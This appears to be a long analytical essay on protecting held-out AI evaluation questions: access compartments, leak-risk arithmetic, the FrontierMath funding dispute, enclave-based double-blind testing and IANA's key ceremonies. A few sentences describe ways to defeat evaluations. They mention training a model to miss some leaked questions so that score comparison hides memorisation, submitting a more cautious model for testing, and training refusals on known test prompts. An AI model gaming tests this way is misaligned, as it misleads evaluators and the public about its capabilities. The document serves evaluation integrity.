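Far more people may be able to reach a secret than an organisation would choose if it stores many projects together. The Indian Express carried a Reuters report on OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that held most of the company's code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see the details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or their weights. These accounts are compatible, because the repository could have exposed a great deal to people who didn't need it without containing the company's most valuable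 secrets.

When many employees share access to a system, an attacker can also get in by taking over any one of their accounts. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers got into OpenAI's monorepo and other internal systems in July 2026, after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

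Reuters noted that the monorepo's size may have put off some intruders for years, but AI agents can now search that much material. They can also search an evaluator's old email and meeting notes, which a bribed employee might once have needed weeks to read. If an agent works through an employee's account, the inventory should list the agent under her name, with everything the account can open. An assistant that searches the whole organisation's documents is riskier, because it may answer from a file that the person asking could not have opened. The evaluator should test this by using an account with no access to held-out questions to ask the assistant for one.

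### Removing access

For each name on the list, someone has to ask what work would stop if that person lost access. If nobody can name any, the access should end. A log of who opened the folder helps, since someone who hasn't opened it in three months probably doesn't need access. The help-desk employee in the example can keep resetting most people's passwords, but not those of the 12 readers.

Letting access expire automatically is easier than remembering to remove it. After two security incidents in spring 2026, including the theft of an API key, METR shortened the life of its credentials and narrowed various permissions. A contractor's account that expires after 30 days will close even if everyone forgets about it, but somebody has to renew the accounts still in use.

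An evaluator can divide access too finely. If only one person can open a block of questions, nobody can correct a mistake in it while she is ill, and the block is lost if she loses the key. Two people with access to each block is a reasonable minimum.

Removing someone's access also protects questions much less than credentials, because former reviewers remember what they read. The evaluator should therefore count everyone who has *ever* read the questions. Suppose 12 people have access at any time and three of them are replaced each year. After four years, 24 people have read the questions, although a count of current accounts would still be 12. If former readers are as likely to leak as current ones, the yearly risk is 38.4% instead of 21.5%. That estimate is probably too high, since former readers forget details and can no longer open the file.

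### Dividing a test set

After removing what access it can, the evaluator divides the 500 questions into five compartments of 100. Each compartment has one author and one reviewer, who checks the questions and their answers. Neither can open any other compartment. If each compartment has its own key, even a mistake in the sharing settings won't expose the rest.

Grading can gradually undo this division. Suppose a grader receives 50 questions each month, chosen at random from all 500. The chance that she hasn't seen a particular question after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so by then she has seen roughly 359 of the 500. She should grade the same block every month instead. If the block's reviewer can do the grading, the evaluator doesn't need to give anyone else access to it, although a reviewer may be slow to notice that an answer he approved is wrong.

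Engineers tend to end up with access to the whole test. The software that gives the test to a model has to open every block, and whoever maintains it can usually read whatever it reads. When a run fails overnight, the quickest way to find out why is to open the log, which contains the question. Although nobody decided that the engineer should read the test, after a year of fixing failures she may have read more of it than any author.

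The evaluator can avoid most of this by giving engineers made-up questions in the same format. The logs should record an item number and an error code instead of the question text. If item 317 keeps failing, someone who is allowed to read that block looks at it. A second person also has to approve changes to the software, because one added line could copy every question to a file. Eddie Tipton showed what an insider can do with code that nobody else checks.

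Transcripts need to be divided in the same way. METR's silos separate them by model, and for each evaluation METR also makes a secret copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. These measures protect information about the models but wouldn't protect a hidden test, since the transcripts from a single model cover all 500 questions. An evaluator would have to divide the transcripts by block as well.

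Dividing a credential means splitting up the actions it allows. An organization could replace the monitoring engineer's account with three accounts held by different people: one that can pause logging, one that can delete old logs, and one that can create new accounts. METR gives administrators separate accounts for administrative work, so someone who takes over an administrator's everyday account doesn't automatically gain the power to grant access.

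### How much division helps

The table compares four arrangements for the 500 questions, assuming the same illustrative 2% risk for each person, independent of everyone else's. The expected loss is the average number of questions leaked per year.

| Arrangement | Chance of any leak | Chance of losing all 500 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people read everything | 21.5% | 21.5% | 108 |
| Five blocks, two readers each | 18.3% | About 1 in 10 million | 20 |
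| Five blocks, two readers each, plus one engineer who reads everything | 19.9% | 2.0% | 29 |
| Two people read everything | 4.0% | 4.0% | 20 |

Dividing the test lowers the chance of any leak only slightly, from 21.5% to 18.3%, and only because there are ten readers instead of 12, but it cuts the expected loss by more than four-fifths. Each block has a 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% chance of leaking, so the expected loss is about four questions per block and 20 in all. If all ten people could read the whole test, the expected loss would be 91 questions, so most of the improvement comes from dividing the test rather than from having fewer readers.

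A question is at risk only from the people who read it, so with two readers per question the average loss is about 4% of the test, whether the evaluator has one block or 50. If two people could do all the work, the chance of any leak would be only 4%, but a leak would expose the whole test. Blocks let ten people share the work without all ten reading every question.

A single engineer with full access undoes much of the benefit of dividing the test. Her access raises the expected loss from 20 to 29, an increase about half as large as the contribution of all ten readers together. It also makes losing the entire test a realistic possibility again. An evaluator that has carefully divided its test among authors and reviewers will often gain more by closing off the engineer's access than by creating more blocks.

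The figure of one in 10 million holds only if the readers are independent of one another, and no evaluator should believe it. A determined buyer can seek the whole test by approaching a reader from each block, as the sellers of India's 2026 medical entrance paper allegedly did with specialists in three subjects. Two readers may be married to each other. If all ten report to a manager who can tell them to send their questions, the manager has access to the whole test and belongs on the list.

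Even one leaked block is enough to spoil a comparison between models, as in the example at the beginning. However, the evaluator can detect the leak by recording a separate score for each block. A model that can solve 40% of the questions and has memorised one block scores 100% on that block and about 40% on each of the others. If random variation between blocks is only a few points, the evaluator will notice the 60-point gap. A developer that suspects the evaluator compares blocks could train its model to get some of the leaked questions wrong.

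### Repeating the count

The evaluator should update the list whenever someone joins, leaves or changes jobs, and whenever it makes a new copy of the questions. METR says that the vast majority of its access changes are routine ones like these, and that it uses periodic reviews to catch anything missed. For a small evaluator, a full recount every three months seems reasonable, with another before each important test.

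Administrators should not do the recount alone, because one who had secretly given herself access could leave herself off the list. Someone else can compare the systems' own records with the list of people who are supposed to have access, and ask about each difference. The recount is most useful if it produces a number that can be compared over time, such as how many people can read each question or how many can reach more than one block.

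The finished inventory is also dangerous, because an outsider with $50,000 for a bribe could use it to find out whom to approach. Only two or three people need the complete version. Everyone else can know the rules, and the people who can read a block can know who else has access to it, without seeing the names for other blocks.

### What compartments cost

The most obvious drawback of dividing access is delay. If only two people can look at item 317 and both are asleep, the test has to wait until morning. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Reuters, wrote that in such a close race AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Dividing access later can also take a lot of engineers' time. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

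Fewer readers also find fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 500 questions have a wrong answer or ambiguous wording, and a reviewer catches 60% of such flaws. One reviewer per block leaves 20 bad questions in the test. A second reviewer, who independently catches 60% of those, leaves eight but raises the expected number of leaked questions from 20 to 29 a year. I think many evaluators would accept that trade, at least while the test is new, since the 12 extra flaws removed would certainly have affected every score. However, a reviewer who sees only one block can't notice that two blocks contain nearly the same question or that one block is much harder than the others. Evaluators can detect the difference in difficulty from earlier models' scores, without anyone reading the questions.

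Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's researchers had seen the evidence and could still review it, but other experts could not use it to find mistakes in METR's reasoning. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

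The least visible drawback of dividing access is that people become less able to notice wrongdoing. If a manager sends one block to a developer as "samples", the readers of the other four blocks may never hear of it. The two who do hear of it can't easily ask colleagues whether this is normal, because talking about the block may break the rules.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a breach of confidentiality from legitimate safety work. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies for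 handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It later said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Balesni said he had permission to speak with the outside researcher and had removed company secrets from what he sent. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may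 have information about the former employees that it cannot properly publish, and the researchers cannot rebut an accusation whose details they say they never received.

Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is accurate, removing the access when she asked would have protected both the executive's email and her. Employees also have reason to want a short access list, because someone who cannot open a file is unlikely to come under suspicion when it leaks.

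Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the way the company communicated the dismissals may have made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. That could happen even if the company was right to dismiss them, because the colleagues don't know which action broke the rules. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations; Mowshowitz quotes this request in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. An evaluator that divides access to its secrets needs a similar rule for its own staff. It could name two people outside the management chain to whom anyone with access may show a question, a message or an order that seems wrong, and say in writing that doing so is never a breach.

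## Testing a model without showing its developer the questions

Compartments limit how many of the evaluator's own staff can read a test. But the model has to receive every question, and many leading models run only on their developers' computers. If the evaluator sends its 500 questions through the developer's interface, they arrive as plain text, and anyone at the developer who can read incoming requests can read them. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but the developer would have to hand over the weights and risk losing control of the model.

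Researchers can easily expose test questions to a developer by testing its model through its own interface. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers in which researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that did not rule out training on users' input. The survey estimated that these researchers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 tests. OpenAI could have used any of these items, but nobody outside the company knows which, if any, it used.

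### Who could leak what

The table compares four ways to run a test when neither side wants to give up its secret.

| Arrangement | Who could leak the questions | Who could leak the answers | Who could leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and no-logging promise | Evaluator's staff; developer's staff who can read requests | Evaluator's staff | Developer's staff |
| Questions shared, answers withheld | Evaluator's staff; any of the developer's staff who get the file | Evaluator's staff; anyone who works them out | Developer's staff |
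| Weights sent to the evaluator | Evaluator's staff | Evaluator's staff | Developer's staff; evaluator's staff |
| Both sent to a secure enclave | Evaluator's staff; anyone who defeats the enclave | Evaluator's staff; anyone who defeats the enclave | Developer's staff; anyone who defeats the enclave |

Under a no-logging promise, the developer agrees not to store the questions or the model's replies. An honest developer can still break the promise by accident, for instance if an engineer turns on detailed logging to find a fault and the stored requests later end up in a training set. A bribed engineer could also store the questions deliberately. The evaluator sees the same replies whether or not the promise is kept. Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of them at Google, write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that such promises have long kept outside evaluators' questions confidential but could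 still fail to prevent inadvertent leaks. A contract is a sensible minimum because it costs little, works with any model and gives the evaluator grounds to sue if the developer breaks it.

A test described as held out may depend on promises from several companies. Scale AI, a data company, built a 600-question chemistry test in partnership with the US government and tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A Scale executive said it was key that the models had never seen the questions. That may well have been true before the first run, but unless Scale ran every model on its own machines, the questions have since passed through other companies' computers.

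Withholding the answers gives the developer less to leak. *DEP*, by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a system that keeps the answers and the scoring program on the evaluator's server. The developer's side receives the questions, sends back the model's replies and gets a score. Calling this leak-proof, as Peng and colleagues do, is too strong. The system can optionally return detailed scores, and if those cover individual questions, a developer can find the answer to every four-option question in at most three submissions by answering A throughout, then B, then C. The developer can also pay experts to solve the questions. Some tests have no answers to withhold. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help someone make a weapon, the request itself must stay secret, because a developer that has it can train the model to refuse that request and little else.

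Sending the weights to the evaluator protects the questions best, and it creates no conflict with the developer if the weights are already public. Developers of other models rarely agree to it. Trask and colleagues say that some evaluators get direct access to weights for purposes such as studying a model's internal activity, but they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret. A trusted third party could hold both the questions and the weights, but then a breach at one organisation could expose both.

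### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, relied on a promise and on withholding some of the answers. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them into online editors. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was funding the test.

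OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. So although the mathematicians were keeping the problems out of their email, OpenAI had a copy of problems its models would be tested on, and its competitors did not.

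Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Even then, Epoch did not say that OpenAI had the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the LessWrong post that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the agreement. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them.

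Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often train on data without noticing. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by testing many experimental versions of a model and keeping whichever does best. Suppose a company tries 20 versions on 300 problems, and each version would solve 25% of them on average. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score nearly 30% on average, although it is no better than the others. I find this objection more serious, because selecting a version this way would not break the promise as Besiroglu described it.

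Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Independent runs can give quite different results. For a later model, o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch reported 11%, as a commenter complained under *Don't over update on FrontierMath results*. This gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the two organizations may have given the model different tools or amounts of computing time, but outsiders could not determine the cause.

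Epoch has since published more exact terms. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that when Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main collection, called Tiers 1–3, but only 237 of the solutions. Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later. OpenAI had 28 of its 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version of the model, solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch withheld. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, so the scores are weak evidence in either direction.

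Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch tested an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, by entering the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, because the usual connection kept timing out. All 48 problems therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, including the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI kept or read them, but Epoch had been relying on OpenAI's restraint for those 20 problems too, at least since that run.

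Epoch AI has set different terms for its newer *FrontierMath* collection of open problems. Nobody has solved these problems, so there is no list of answers for an employee to sell. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions and has committed to offering it to everyone on the same basis.

### Mistakes that few people could see

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. People then checked the flags, and the final figure was higher. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. After the revision, scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar. People who had used the old version to compare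 models were therefore not badly misled, but anyone who had used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do underestimated the models.

Secrecy may have contributed to the errors, though this is an inference and not Epoch's own explanation. Only a few people could read any given FrontierMath problem, and fewer readers find fewer mistakes, as with the evaluator's compartments. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so few readers of a public version could have found its flaws. The OpenAI employees with access to most of the solutions could also have noticed wrong ones.

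Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor examine a random sample of the questions, a check that needs only a few readers. If a fraction *q* of the whole test is sound, the chance that all *k* sampled questions are sound is about *q*ᵏ. A test in which only 95% of questions are sound would pass a check of 100 questions with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. By the same formula, an auditor who sampled ten of the original FrontierMath problems would have had a 99.6% chance of including a faulty one. But an auditor who recognises only one fault in five would have had a 58% chance of noticing any. For very hard questions, finding an auditor who can judge them matters more than the size of the sample.

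An AI model may be the best available judge, as it apparently was for Epoch. But an evaluator that asks a commercial model to check its questions sends them to that model's developer. To keep them secret, the evaluator would need to run a model on its own machines or use the same protection it uses for the test itself.

The evaluator can also publish a lot about its test without revealing the held-out questions. CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026, is the centre that tests AI models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends releasing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding out the rest. Evaluators that cannot release any transcripts can still describe how they set up the test and looked for cheating. CAISI also suggests that test writers consider giving out solutions only on request,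 to keep them out of training data.

CAISI learnt the value of published transcripts from its own mistake. It had been running a well-known programming test with internet access, and found out that other evaluators ran it without access only when it read the transcripts they had posted. Epoch already does much of what CAISI recommends. It has published 12 of its problems, along with logs of models' attempts, the full instructions and the computing limits. Outsiders can use these to judge whether the test is fair, but not whether the answer to a particular private problem is right.

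An evaluator could also show the auditor good questions and then test models with bad ones. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, in which the evaluator publishes a short code calculated from each question and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the question, but the evaluator cannot later produce a different question that fits it. The auditor asks the evaluator to reveal the question and random number behind each code in the sample, and during the test the developer can demand proof that the evaluator is using the committed questions.

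### Inside the enclave

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside a secure enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, meaning that the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, supplied PySyft, a program that coordinated the two sides.

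AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test by MLCommons. The reserve set consists of prompts that no model has processed, so they could not have leaked through an earlier run. They include requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. Suppliers wrote them under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons limited access even for the working groups that had defined the hazards.

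In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, either side can rent the machine and start the enclave. That side can also switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. The processor creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who removed a memory chip would find only encrypted data.

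As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. By the time the enclave is ready, it has a list of fingerprints covering everything from the lowest-level software to the program that will run the test.

Attestation lets both sides check that list remotely. The processor signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. Each side sends a random number with its request, and the signed report must include that number so that the operator can't replay an old report from when the machine was running the right software. The report also contains a public key that the enclave just created. Both sides encrypt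 what they send with this key, so only the enclave they checked can read the data.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. Ideally the software has a reproducible build, meaning that anyone can build the program from the public source code and get exactly the same file. If AVERI does this and gets the fingerprint in the report, it knows that nobody has added a line that copies the questions. AVERI can also rely on an auditor it trusts to do this check. One honest auditor who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution by publishing it.

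After these checks, each side uploads its code and its secrets, which are the weights for Google and the questions for AVERI. Neither side's code runs until both have approved it. Because both may want to keep parts of their code secret, they can black out those parts, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, because it can't send a question over the internet, but not one that opens a network connection.

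Finally, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. The form of the result determines how much it reveals about the questions. A score from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, so it contains less than nine bits of information, about as much as one typed character. A transcript of the replies would give away most of the questions.

### How far AVERI had to trust Google

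The actual test did not fully follow this procedure. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts, and replacing them with public ones would have been too much work for this project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against an agreed list. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted the limitation. The gap is serious because attestation shows only which program is running. If the program contains a hidden line that sends the questions elsewhere, the enclave will still run it and sign a correct report.

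Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders could not produce identical builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses Google's private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. AVERI did not independently verify the attestation report, because Google's own services signed and verified it.

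People who use an enclave normally assume that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against them. In this case Google was the cloud company, but it also owned the model and was the company AVERI wanted to keep the questions from. Every gap that Trask and colleagues describe is a place where AVERI had to trust Google. Isaac and colleagues' announcement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. The arrangement made it much less likely that questions would end up in Google's training data by accident, which is probably the more common problem. It would have given less protection against a determined effort by Google, or by a Google engineer able to change the hidden code. An evaluator could close some of the gaps by renting the machine from a different company and doing its own check of the report.

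The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. A developer could upload a more cautious version for the test. Attestation would not reveal this, because the evaluator has no fingerprint of the public model to compare against. The evaluator could send a few hundred unimportant questions to both models and check whether the replies differ more than chance would explain.

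Speed is a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on newer chips, though NVIDIA sells those chips. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Model size is a harder problem. The test used one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it would need at least 13 such processors with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

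An enclave that blocks all outgoing data also prevents the model from searching the web, which Epoch allows on FrontierMath. A search query can contain much of the question, so an evaluator that wants both secrecy and realistic research tasks has to compromise on one of them.

Trask and colleagues do not report Gemini's score, so their paper offers evidence that two organisations can run such a test but none about the model. It goes well beyond an earlier trial in 2024, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five sample questions. That trial tested the technical setup without putting anyone's secrets at risk.

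### Doing without the special hardware

*TRUCE*, by Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, proposed testing models in enclaves two years before Google's announcement. The system they built also supports secure multi-party computation, which does not depend on a chip manufacturer. In this method, two computers calculate a result together without either revealing its data to the other.

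The basic idea is to split each number into random-looking pieces. Suppose the evaluator has 7 and the developer has 5, and they want only the sum. The evaluator splits 7 into 52 and −45 and sends the developer −45. The developer splits 5 into −31 and 36 and sends the evaluator 36. The evaluator adds 52 and 36 to get 88, the developer adds −45 and −31 to get −76, and the two totals add up to 12. In a real system, the pieces come from a range chosen so that one piece alone reveals nothing. With a plain sum, the evaluator can still find the developer's number by subtracting 7 from 12, but a test score reveals much less about the model's weights. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange more messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

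Those messages add a lot of overhead. Rajore and colleagues measured this overhead on Llama 2, a public model with seven billion parameters, using a language test with 5,153 items.

| Method | Time per item | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | About 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | About 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
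| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 17.6 hours | 199,000 gigabytes |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time, while the cryptographic method took some 230 times as long. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is fair for a small model and short texts, but frontier models are much larger and may write many pages before they answer. The method also requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights. Its efficient versions assume that both sides run the agreed program faithfully, and a coerced engineer could violate that assumption by altering the program on one side. Stronger versions don't need this assumption. For now, an enclave is more practical for testing a large proprietary model, even though it requires trusting the manufacturer.

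### The evaluator's own staff

Neither method hides the questions from the evaluator. In Google's test, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, and its staff read the replies to judge them. Anyone at AVERI who could open the prompts could have photographed them just as easily as if AVERI had used an ordinary connection to Google.

The enclave still reduces the total risk. If the same illustrative 2% yearly risk applies to each of the evaluator's 12 readers and to 30 people at the developer who could read the questions in its request logs, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 57%. The enclave lowers it to 21.5% by removing those 30 people's access. But all of the remaining risk is then at the evaluator, so someone who wants the questions would know to approach its 12 readers, and the evaluator may be a much smaller organisation than the developer, with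 less money for security.

The evaluator can make that group smaller by putting the grading program in the enclave as well and releasing only the scores. This is easy for mathematics problems with a single right answer. Deciding whether a reply would help someone build a weapon takes more judgment, and an automatic grader will sometimes get it wrong. When a score looks odd, somebody has to read the replies to find out why. It would be safer to release only those replies to one grader who has already read that block than to give the whole team a transcript of the test.

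## Holding oversight credentials so that no one can use them alone

A signing key can be used without anyone seeing it, unlike a test question, which a reviewer has to read in order to check. An organisation can therefore set up the key so that it works only when several custodians act together.

This protection has to last for the key's whole life. Requiring three directors to approve each signature achieves little if the technician who created the key kept a copy, or if an old backup still contains it. Few organisations publish how they create and back up their keys, but IANA, which manages the top level of the internet's naming system, publishes its rules and films its staff following them.

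### The life of the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check whether anyone altered an address in transit. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, and the root key authenticates those of the highest level. Someone who had the root key and could intercept a person's traffic could send that person's computer false addresses with signatures that looked valid.

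IANA keeps the root zone key signing key (KSK) at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. It usually holds four ceremonies a year to use the key, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), staff create a new key inside a hardware security module (HSM) in front of witnesses, and announce its fingerprint so that the witnesses can later confirm that IANA is using that key. Staff then make two encrypted copies for each site, and couriers carry the copies in sealed bags.

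No one may use the new key until every copy has arrived. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires IANA to treat the key as compromised and never use it if the couriers lose track of a copy, even briefly. Discarding a key at this stage causes little disruption because nobody relies on it yet.

Each site has two safes, one for the HSMs and one for the smart cards that activate them. Different people know the two combinations, and none of them may serve at both sites. The smart-card safe contains a deposit box for each of the site's seven Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community who are not affiliated with IANA's operator, its parent ICANN, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. A box opens only with both the officer's key and a key that IANA's ceremony administrator holds. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone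 is in the ceremony room or the cage around the safes, the same kind of rule that would have obstructed John Walker.

To activate an HSM, three of the seven officers insert their cards in turn, and enough officers must stay while it is active. IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it, so an officer who forgets the PIN can look it up. The boxes, the safes and the people in the room protect the cards. A signing needs at least nine people, counting the officers, the people who open the safes, two internal witnesses and two administrators.

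The participants also have to check that they are signing the right request. A Verisign representative they know can read out the request's fingerprint over a loudspeaker, or software can check the request against the previous one. One ceremony produces signatures for about 90 days, in nine slots of ten days, so the officers don't have to travel every ten days. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so none gives anyone permanent power.

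Restoring the backups requires a separate quorum. IANA encrypts them with a storage key and divides that key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven other volunteers keep the shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places, so a thief would need five shares and an encrypted copy from one of IANA's safes. Each volunteer must prove every year that they still have their share, so IANA can discover a missing one while the HSMs still work.

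A backup also needs a device that can use it. According to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, IANA generated a root key in 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs were nearing the end of their life. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports that a change in the hardware rules has since allowed devices from other suppliers, and that IANA has installed a Thales model for the next key it generated.

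### Emergency access and destruction

Sometimes three officers cannot reach a site before the current signatures expire. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows them to send their box keys by courier if there is time. Otherwise IANA's staff drill the boxes open, filming the event and signing statements about what they did.

IANA's own staff can therefore bypass the quorum. The cards are in IANA's building and the PIN is public, so staff who could open the safes could drill into the boxes that hold the cards. They would have trouble hiding the damaged boxes and broken seals from the officers at the next ceremony, so the officers protect the key mainly against secret use. That may be enough for IANA, which has to keep the internet working and does so in public. An AI developer whose managers might be compromised needs something stronger,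 such as custodians who keep their cards outside the building.

Emergency access is often the weakest part of a quorum. If a company requires three of five custodians to use a key but keeps a complete copy in the director's safe in case they are all away, anyone who can open the safe can use the key alone. It is safer to create a new key in an emergency. For example, if neither of IANA's sites is available, IANA generates a temporary key in another HSM and publishes the matching public key, without trying to recover the old private key.

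It would also need a new key if someone calculated the private key from the public one, which a quorum cannot prevent. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) describes unconfirmed rumours in November of a fast way to do this for RSA, the type of key that IANA uses, but reports no evidence of a breakthrough.

After a new key replaces an old one, IANA keeps the old key for 30 days and then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site. Staff delete it from the HSMs, confirm the deletion, make new backups that contain only current keys, and destroy the earlier backups. The last two steps are easy to forget, but a stolen backup containing the old key would endanger any computer that still trusted that key.

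The devices need the same care. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), two HSMs were destroyed at the ceremony in El Segundo on 12 August. IANA published a certificate of their destruction, the annotated script, the computer's logs and footage from three cameras. The logs also show that the participants signed several alternative sets of keys, for going ahead with a planned change of root key and for postponing or reversing it. The change was due on 11 October, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, and with these sets ready IANA could postpone or reverse it without calling the officers together again.

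### Splitting a key

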